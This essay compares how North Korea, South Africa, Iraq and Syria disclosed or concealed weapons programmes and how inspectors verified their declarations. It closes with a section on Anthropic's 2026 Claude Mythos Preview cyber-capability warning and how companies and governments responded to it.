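In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions to learn whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused, and emptied the reactor so fast that by 2 June the inspectors had lost the chance. The United States sought UN sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and his visit led to new talks and the Agreed Framework of October 1994.

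North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA supervision and eventually dismantle them. The United States agreed to organise a consortium to build it two modern power reactors for about $4 billion, and to arrange fuel oil deliveries in the meantime. North Korea did not have to explain its nuclear past until much of the reactor project was complete, just before the main nuclear parts arrived. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, estimated that this point was at least five to seven years away. By 2000 the expected date had slipped to about 2004, according to Albright and Wolfsthal in *Presentations by David Albright*.

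Supporters said the deal did not depend on trust, since inspectors would watch the frozen plants and the benefits would stop if North Korea cheated. The plutonium figures support them. A larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, or 280 to 350 kg from 1996 to 2002. North Korea might have missed that date even without the deal, and it never finished the reactor. More than a decade after the freeze ended, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* estimated the country's entire stock of separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kg.

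Critics objected that North Korea was getting reactors, oil and better relations in return for stopping what it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. This objection is somewhat overstated, because the treaty allows a state to separate plutonium if it declares the material and accepts inspection. But North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and was still keeping inspectors from the evidence. It also kept the unloaded fuel, which Albright estimated to contain about 25 kg of plutonium, so it could resume quickly if it ended the freeze.

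In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped soon after. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* recounts. It tested a bomb in 2006 and showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010. The small Yongbyon reactor appeared to be running again in late 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025).

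Judged on plutonium alone, the deal was probably worth making for its eight years of delay, especially as Fischer notes that nobody seemed able to offer a credible alternative. The two governments managed this without an honest account of the past because inspectors could see whether the known plants were idle. But watching those plants could not reveal enrichment somewhere else, so, as with the declaration, nobody could check whether the deal covered everything.

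### How much the admission added

South Africa decided to disarm before it disclosed its bombs, and for other reasons. Stumpf says the bombs became superfluous once the external threat had gone. The Soviet Union was in retreat, and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. The Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom* suggested a less flattering motive, that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority about to take power. On either account, the government had already chosen to give up the bombs, so it had less to lose by declaring them truthfully.

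South Africa's case helps separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of intention. From October 1991 to March 1993 the country had no bombs and apparently didn't want any, and de Klerk's speech didn't change that. The speech led to the opening of the weapons workshops to inspectors, who could then trace the bomb uranium back to the declared stock and watch workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. It helped less in accounting for the missing uranium, because South Africa had already been sharing the plant's records before the admission. The CIA doubted that the admission alone would end the controversy, and expected the African National Congress, soon to be the governing party, to ask for more details.

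Other countries rewarded South Africa by treating it as a normal state. It kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection, whereas the United States removed even a cylinder of uranium gas from Libya when Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Kelley attributes the difference to trust. Some of that trust surely came from South Africa's change of government in 1994, but how much is impossible to tell from a single case.

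North Korea still faced enemies it feared, and had more to lose than South Africa by telling the truth. If it had hidden several kilograms of plutonium, a full account would have meant giving up the means to make a bomb. If it had hidden only a few grams, a full account would have ended the suspicion that it already had a bomb, which was part of its bargaining power.

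## Iraq and a true denial that was not believed

Iraq and North Korea both began with false declarations. Unlike North Korea, Iraq soon destroyed most of what it had hidden, but it did so secretly and without keeping proper records. When it later told the truth, few governments believed it, and in March 2003 the United States led an invasion to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Weapons destroyed without records

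In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and all missiles with ranges above 150 km. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to disclose everything, and inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission would check its declarations. Until the Council was satisfied, Iraq could not freely export oil.

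The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American, British and Australian team that searched Iraq after the invasion, used captured documents and interviews with former officials to work out what the government had done. In its first declaration, Iraq listed only some of its missiles and chemical weapons and left out its biological and nuclear programmes. Security officers hid truckloads of technical papers and moved some of the nuclear ones around the country in a railway carriage. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, expected sanctions to last three years at most, so he thought he could wait them out.

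The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. This brought Iraq closer to obeying the resolution, but Iraq could not take credit without admitting that its declaration had been false. It also did not document the destruction. Inspectors could count the weapons they destroyed themselves, but they had only Iraq's word for the rest. In South Africa, inspectors had 15 years of plant records. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons in secret had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

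### Kamel's defection

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied ever putting them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan on 9 August. Fearing what he would tell the UN, Iraq withdrew its latest biological declaration, which it had called full and final, and admitted to a larger programme.

Iraq also decided to give up the hidden papers and blame Kamel for hiding them. Soldiers had already burned about a quarter of the papers when they received orders to take the rest to Kamel's chicken farm. Officials then sent Rolf Ekeus, the head of the Special Commission, to see what they claimed to have found. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.

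The papers were genuine and useful, but they also proved that Iraq's leaders had been deceiving the inspectors for four years. The Special Commission responded by searching for documents as well as weapons, and by concentrating on sites connected with the most senior officials. Iraq had expected credit for its new openness but got more intrusive inspections. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes this predicament, in which Iraq's leaders could not get sanctions lifted either by revealing more or by continuing to deny. Iraqi officials made matters worse by continuing to act as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*.

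The CIA reached a similar conclusion in a January 2006 review of its own mistakes, which the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained. In passages published by TIME, the review describes "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" that analysts took as further proof of concealment. Another passage, quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), faults analysts for spending too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed its ways and that its statements were mostly true by late 1995.

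Two discoveries in 1998 ended the inspections. Iraq had declared that the special missile warheads it destroyed in secret had never held chemical agents, but laboratories found traces of the nerve agent VX on some of the fragments. American tests confirmed the result, while French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. In July, inspectors at air force headquarters found a document recording how many chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials snatched it back. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that the officials feared Iran would use such papers to claim compensation. In this case they were hiding evidence of old crimes, not of existing weapons, but the inspectors could not have known that. Iraq suspended cooperation in August. The inspectors left on 15 December, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and did not return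 for almost four years.

### The declaration of December 2002

In November 2002, as American forces gathered around Iraq, the Security Council demanded a new declaration and unrestricted access. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December, in which it maintained it had no banned weapons left.

Hans Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January that most of the pages reprinted earlier documents and that he had found no new evidence in them to settle the open questions. One question concerned the air force document, which Iraq had finally handed over. It recorded about 13,000 chemical bombs dropped on Iran, but Iraq had declared 19,500, leaving 6,500 unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but it had no convincing proof. Blix said Iraq had not shown what had happened to the bombs or the anthrax, but he did not say that they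 still existed.

Hans Blix's UN inspection teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 km, and Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March. They could check what Iraq was doing in 2003 far better than they could check what it had done with its weapons in 1991.

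France, Germany and Russia thought the gaps were a reason to go on inspecting. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called them a further breach of Iraq's obligations. His government had made up its mind about the weapons months earlier. CIA analysts wrote in *Iraq* (2002), a paper dated 1 August, that Saddam had kept up his chemical weapons work and expanded his missile and biological programmes since 1998. That autumn, the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that he might have as much as 500 tons of chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that such estimates rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they expected little because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things.

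The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's WMD capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". It found a few old chemical munitions and no credible sign that Iraq had started making new ones. It did not rule out that some weapons had survived, though too few to matter militarily. Iraq's denial was therefore true on the question that mattered most to other governments.

The denial covered what Iraq had, but not what Saddam intended. The Survey Group also concluded that he meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied mainly on former officials, some of whom feared prosecution. But nearly all the senior ones thought he had not given up such weapons for good. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought Iraq could have had them again within two years. Even a government that believed the whole declaration would have had reason to worry about lifting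 sanctions.

### The weight of a liar's denial

Bayes' rule, which calculates how new evidence should change a belief, can illustrate the effect of Iraq's record. Suppose an official thinks a state is as likely to have disarmed as not, and assumes that a disarmed state would always deny having weapons. If the state has a clean record, the official might think there is only a 20% chance that it would deny having weapons while still armed. A denial would then raise the official's estimate of the chance that it has disarmed from 50% to 83%. If the state has often lied, the official might put the chance of a false denial at 95%, and the same denial would raise the estimate only to 51%.

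Past lies can also lower the official's initial belief that Iraq has disarmed. If that belief starts at 20%, the denial raises it to 21%. Clean inspections are less convincing too, because a practised deceiver might pass them. If the official thinks an armed Iraq would pass 80% of the time, passing raises the belief only from 21% to 25%. The CIA's reviewers described the same way of thinking when they wrote that proof of successful deception "becomes a heavy factor" in an analyst's later judgements.

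The American government also discounted private denials. According to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, and several Iraqi scientists gave American intelligence accurate accounts. The agencies largely set these aside and used exiles' claims instead, despite the CIA's own misgivings about them.

### Why Iraq left the doubt in place

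Saddam told his American interrogator that he had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, to deter Iran, which he regarded as Iraq's main enemy. The Iraq Survey Group accepted this, and judged that his bluff had made it too dangerous for him to show clearly that he had disarmed. But he was a prisoner concerned with his place in history, and might have preferred to be remembered as a strategist. His government had also publicly denied having the weapons, so any bluff had to depend on hints and on obstructing inspectors.

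Saddam's hints did persuade his own generals that he had weapons of mass destruction in reserve. When he told them in December 2002 that he had none, their morale collapsed. One of his ministers, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, recalled wondering whether Saddam had hidden something after all, because the Americans seemed so certain.

Coe and Vaynman think investigators overstated Iran's importance, and that Saddam mainly feared what inspections would reveal about his own security. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Organisation, which had hidden Iraq's weapons papers, also guarded Saddam. To confirm that it had stopped hiding them, inspectors had to question its officers and search its offices and Saddam's palaces, and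 in doing so they could also learn how to reach him.

Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this explanation, since he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at such sites. A former official also told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam had kept inspectors out of a party headquarters in 1998 because he thought they could pinpoint his position for American bombers. Senior officials in Washington generally read such refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Iraq was refusing access to protect the regime.

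In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States needed more access than Saddam could safely allow, so no deal was possible. They argue that a dense enough network of inspectors would have satisfied Washington, and cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that this was feasible. The comparison is weak because the Survey Group had access that no government could offer and remain in power. It had Saddam and many of his ministers in custody, and its staff had scanned about 36 million pages of captured documents.

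This explanation also fits the 1990s better than the last months before the war. In December 2002 Saddam ordered his commanders to cooperate completely, including by showing inspectors the Republican Guard's battle plans. Invasion had become a greater danger to him than inspection. Iraq still resisted private interviews with its scientists for a time, but it gave inspectors much more access than before, and the United States was no more willing to believe it.

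By then Iraq also could not prove its case. After the air force document came to light in 1998, Saddam set up a committee to purge his weapons factories of records from the old programmes, so that inspectors would not find any more. Some of those records might have helped confirm what Iraq had destroyed. He may not have seen the need for proof, since he assumed that the Americans already knew the true state of his weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

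### Whether any disclosure would have been enough

This assumes that the United States could have been persuaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians of the war into a security school, which holds that Washington mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, Washington would still have had its main reason for war even if a perfect declaration had removed the public argument for it.

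A good deal of evidence supports this view. The National Security Archive found that the government's publicity campaign for war began before the intelligence findings meant to justify it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the public and secret versions of the government's intelligence estimate and showed that the public version left out the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program." MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, argued that inspections had worked and that the crisis came from Washington's aim of changing the regime, which no other member of the Security Council had officially adopted. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, Saddam also made several private approaches to Washington, which rebuffed them all.

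On the other side, the official American WMD Commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had believed what they told the president and were "simply wrong", though it did not examine how politicians used the intelligence. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, writing on Duck of Minerva, argue that the main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. American leaders could have sincerely believed in the weapons and also have wanted Saddam gone either way. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported, thought the United States could not have kept the large force it had built up around Iraq there for long, which would have left American leaders little time to change their minds in any case.

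The case is therefore poor evidence that a believable declaration would have prevented the war. It is much better evidence about whether a true denial will be believed, because people who did not want a war also doubted Iraq. Blix, for example, wanted more time for inspections but could not confirm that the declaration was complete. The case also does not show that honesty fails, because Iraq told the truth only after it had spent years lying and had destroyed much of the evidence that could have supported its claims. A full declaration in April 1991 would have let inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. It is impossible to know whether the United States would then have agreed to lift sanctions while Saddam remained in power.

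## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

In September 2013 Syria promised to declare and give up its chemical weapons, as Iraq had in 1991. Few governments believed Iraq's last declaration, although it was true on the most important point. Syria's declaration was partly false, but other governments still used it to remove and destroy more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals.

### The deal after Ghouta

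On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Washington and from Russia, his main ally, Assad agreed to disclose and hand over his stockpile, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this treaty requires members to declare their weapons and factories and has its own inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

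On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council approved an unusually fast timetable, which required Syria to destroy its equipment for making chemical weapons by 1 November and eliminate the weapons by mid-2014. The usual figure for the chemicals Syria declared is about 1,300 tonnes. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) cites a figure of around 1,200 tons from Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks. American officials had estimated about 1,000 tonnes, so the declared total didn't look suspiciously low.

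Syria was supposed to ship out the most dangerous chemicals by the end of 2013 and nearly all the rest by early February 2014. It missed both deadlines, citing the civil war, and the last shipment left on 23 June. An American ship neutralised part of the cargo at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

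### Twenty-six open questions

Verifying the destruction of what Syria had declared could not show whether it had declared everything. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out. The team interviewed Syrian officials, compared their answers with documents and took samples. At a military research site that Syria had left out of its declaration, inspectors found traces of sarin and of VX, another nerve agent. Like the wipes from North Korea's glove boxes, these traces could show that something had been left out, but not how much.

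Syria usually responded to such findings by amending its declaration, which it did at least 17 times by 2021. Each amendment confirmed that the previous version had been incomplete. The team recorded 26 outstanding issues, of which the OPCW had resolved seven by May 2026. The OPCW describes the other 19 as a serious concern because they involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, or whose fate inspectors have been unable to verify.

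As in Iraq, weapons that inspectors cannot account for may no longer exist. In a Security Council debate recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia's delegate accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. The chemical attacks did not stop, which weakens this complaint.

### The attacks that followed

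Many of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could keep legally because it has everyday uses such as purifying water. The treaty forbids chlorine only as a weapon, so even a complete and honest declaration could have left Assad with the means for these attacks.

In late March 2017, Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Ltamenah three times with chemical weapons, twice with sarin, according to a later OPCW investigation. On 4 April, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. One of its strongest pieces of evidence came from samples of the sarin ingredients that Syria had handed over under the 2013 deal. Investigators found that the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun had most likely come from the same original stockpile. If so, either the declaration had omitted some of those ingredients or Syria had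 kept back part of what it declared.

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack. It struck again, with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma in April 2018. Syria and Russia denied that the government had carried out any of these chemical attacks.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle every open question about its original declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension had no visible effect on Syria's willingness to disclose. It also can't explain why the attacks ended, since the last one Sheikhani mentions took place in 2019.

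### What the new government let inspectors see

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, went to Damascus and called the visit a "reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around the capital in March and April 2025. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that the sites included parts of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which outsiders had long believed to be central to the weapons programme.

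Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have played some part in the programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 of these and concluded that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four. If the same share holds for the rest, the original declaration may have left out about 20 locations in total. That estimate is probably too high if inspectors visited the most suspicious locations first.

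In August 2025 inspectors sampled rotting, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January contained a second agent. The same month, the inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the inspectors had to leave Syria because of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran.

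They returned in the spring, and in May they made the most important find so far, at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said it consisted of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *remnants of assads chemical weapons programme recovered*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* notes that the bombs were the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

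In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and the two sites where it was now storing them. In August inspectors checked the stores against the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were empty, because their category covers only unfilled munitions and equipment, as ThePrint explains, but they were the first declared Syrian chemical weapons whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

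The search was still producing results in November. Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, said a team had found what looked like equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). A Syrian minister also announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile" (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Dallafior's speech the next day mentioned only the bombs, at least in Ibrahim's account, so the minister may have been describing part of the same operation.

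### How right the inspectors were

The inspectors were right to refuse for more than a decade to call the declaration complete. It omitted a factory, a chemical and dozens of munitions, and these were not bookkeeping errors. Russia still questions whether Assad's government was responsible, since armed groups controlled much of the country during the war and the Islamic State used mustard gas. Such groups might account for a few stray shells or barrels, but they had no air force and therefore little reason to stock aerial bombs.

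The inspectors' larger fear, that Syria hid large stocks of chemical agent, is unproven, since nobody has announced a find on that scale. All 19 issues were still open in September 2026. Assad's forces may have used up what they kept, or secretly destroyed some of it as Iraq did. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after he fell, which may have destroyed both weapons and evidence. The stocks may also still be there. Syria has handed over around 100,000 documents, by Sheikhani's count, and these may eventually settle some of the questions. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub, who has every reason to want the matter closed, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration.

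The treaty's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, before Syria's declaration was complete. As of late May, Syria had not completed any of the three measures demanded in 2020, but the treaty's members had decided in November 2025 that the Council could take progress into account. Iraq, by contrast, got more intrusive inspections when it admitted having biological weapons in 1995. Other governments probably responded differently because Iraq's leaders were confessing to their own lies, while Syria's new leaders were exposing those of an enemy they had just overthrown. Syria's new leaders had little to lose by telling the truth, and other governments had little reason to think they were hiding anything on Assad's behalf.

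### Whether the deal was worth making

The best argument for the 2013 agreement is that it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Air strikes could not safely have destroyed that much material spread around a country at war, and no inspector could have checked the result. In the summer of 2014, as the last shipments were leaving, the Islamic State was seizing large parts of eastern Syria. Ten years later Assad's army collapsed within days, and Israel's foreign minister said his country had bombed the remaining weapons so that they would not "fall into the hands of radicals". The danger would have been far greater if the whole stockpile had still been in Syria.

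But the share removed is a poor guide to how safe Syrians were afterwards. Suppose Assad had hidden only enough ingredients to make 13 tonnes of sarin, 1% of the declared total. That much sarin would have filled more than 200 rockets of the kind fired at Ghouta, which hold roughly 60 kg each. Small omissions mattered little between the superpowers, but a government can terrorise civilians sheltering in cellars with very few chemical weapons.

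Critics can also point out that the deal gave Assad time. It removed the threat of American strikes in 2013, and the first strike came only in April 2017, after three years of chlorine attacks. American leaders had an interest in calling their agreement a success. In July 2014 the secretary of state, John Kerry, said the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out, but the OPCW had verified only the removal of what Syria had declared. After the discovery in May 2026, Britain's delegate told the Security Council that it was further proof of Assad's attempt to "actively deceive the international community", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

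It is much less certain whether there would have been fewer attacks without the deal. Assad used sarin at Ghouta before the deal. Afterwards his forces relied mainly on chlorine, which usually kills far fewer people, and no later attack came close to Ghouta's death toll. A shortage of sarin could explain this, but so could fear of new air strikes. If he had kept the full stockpile and survived a limited American bombing campaign, he would have had much more sarin to use. Treaty membership also gave the OPCW legal authority to investigate him, and the chemicals he surrendered helped link his government to the Khan Shaykhun attack.

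Removing the weapons Syria declared was therefore probably worthwhile, even though the declaration was dishonest. The weak penalties for breaking the agreement gave Syria more cover than the declaration, which the OPCW never accepted as complete. The Security Council had resolved in 2013 to impose measures on Syria if it did not comply, but Russia could veto them. In November 2017, three weeks after the joint investigation blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

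## The Claude Mythos warning of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, an American frontier developer, announced that an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, whereas Syria declared its chemical weapons under threat of air strikes. Companies and governments mostly believed the warning, and many acted on it. Some also took it as a sign that Anthropic had moved ahead of its rivals.

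### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A criminal or a hostile state with a similar model could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them.

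Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds competing models.

Anthropic published test results along with the warning. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Each model tried to turn flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

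Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because developers had not yet fixed them. For some of these, it published a hash, which is a short code computed from the document describing the flaw. Nobody can recover the text from the code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A match can't show how serious the flaw is, or whether the thousands of findings without hashes are real.

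### How much outsiders could check

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The researchers estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so they could not say whether the model would get into a well-protected one.

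The research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in developing exploits, with a likely range of three to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose in May to more than three times its 2025 level, but Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily audited software.

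Finding flaws was also much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had separately reported 530 to open-source developers, who had fixed 75. Many of these developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the company withheld details and expected the public to trust it.

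Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public list of findings nearly five months after the launch. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 202 fixes in the list, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both the model and the software's developers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the developers 51.3%. In April, however, contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The model probably overstates severity, but by May it had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as serious, and about 3,000 would remain even if developers accepted only half of those ratings.

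### "Fear-based marketing" and OpenAI's next move

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed Mythos on 21 April in *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. Ding quotes him as calling Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". A Chinese business article, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, also suggested a commercial motive. It imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too".

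Anthropic stood to gain from the warning because it planned to charge partners for the model once their free use ran out. But the warning could be both true and good advertising, and outside tests support its central claim about exploits. Altman also had a commercial interest, since he had a competing product to sell.

A week before the podcast, his company, OpenAI, had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The model was a version of an existing one with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI also extended a special-access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Apparently referring to Anthropic, it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

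The same day, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the new model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. The timing fits that reading, but OpenAI had started the access programme in February and said it was preparing for more capable models of its own. Ding cautions that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Also, giving defenders more access would not be a race in Ding's sense, whereas hurrying the research that produces more capable models would be.

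OpenAI's reaction to news of a rival's progress in mathematics is better documented. The company reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. No safety warning was involved, but the episode shows that a frontier developer can change its plans quickly when it suspects it is behind.

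### How governments responded

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models.

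The Trump administration had favoured light regulation of AI. On 2 June the president signed an order that lets developers voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led officials to speed up policy work they had already begun. The day before the president signed the order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

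Fortune (2026) reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to its frontier models. American export rules also cover foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company suspended the models for everyone. By October it was offering a newer Mythos model to vetted security professionals.

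Commentators in China worried that the country had no access to the model, and few doubted what Anthropic said about it, according to ChinaTalk. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, but Chinese security companies could neither use the model nor see what it had found. At an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and the company refused. American officials thought that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times story.

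Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, made the clearest call for China to catch up. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a speech on 24 June, Zhou compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and argued that China needed its own version to deter the United States. Zhou's company could profit from such a project, and the speech did not commit the government to one.

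Chinese officials were anxious too. By August they saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented China's exclusion from even ordinary use, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

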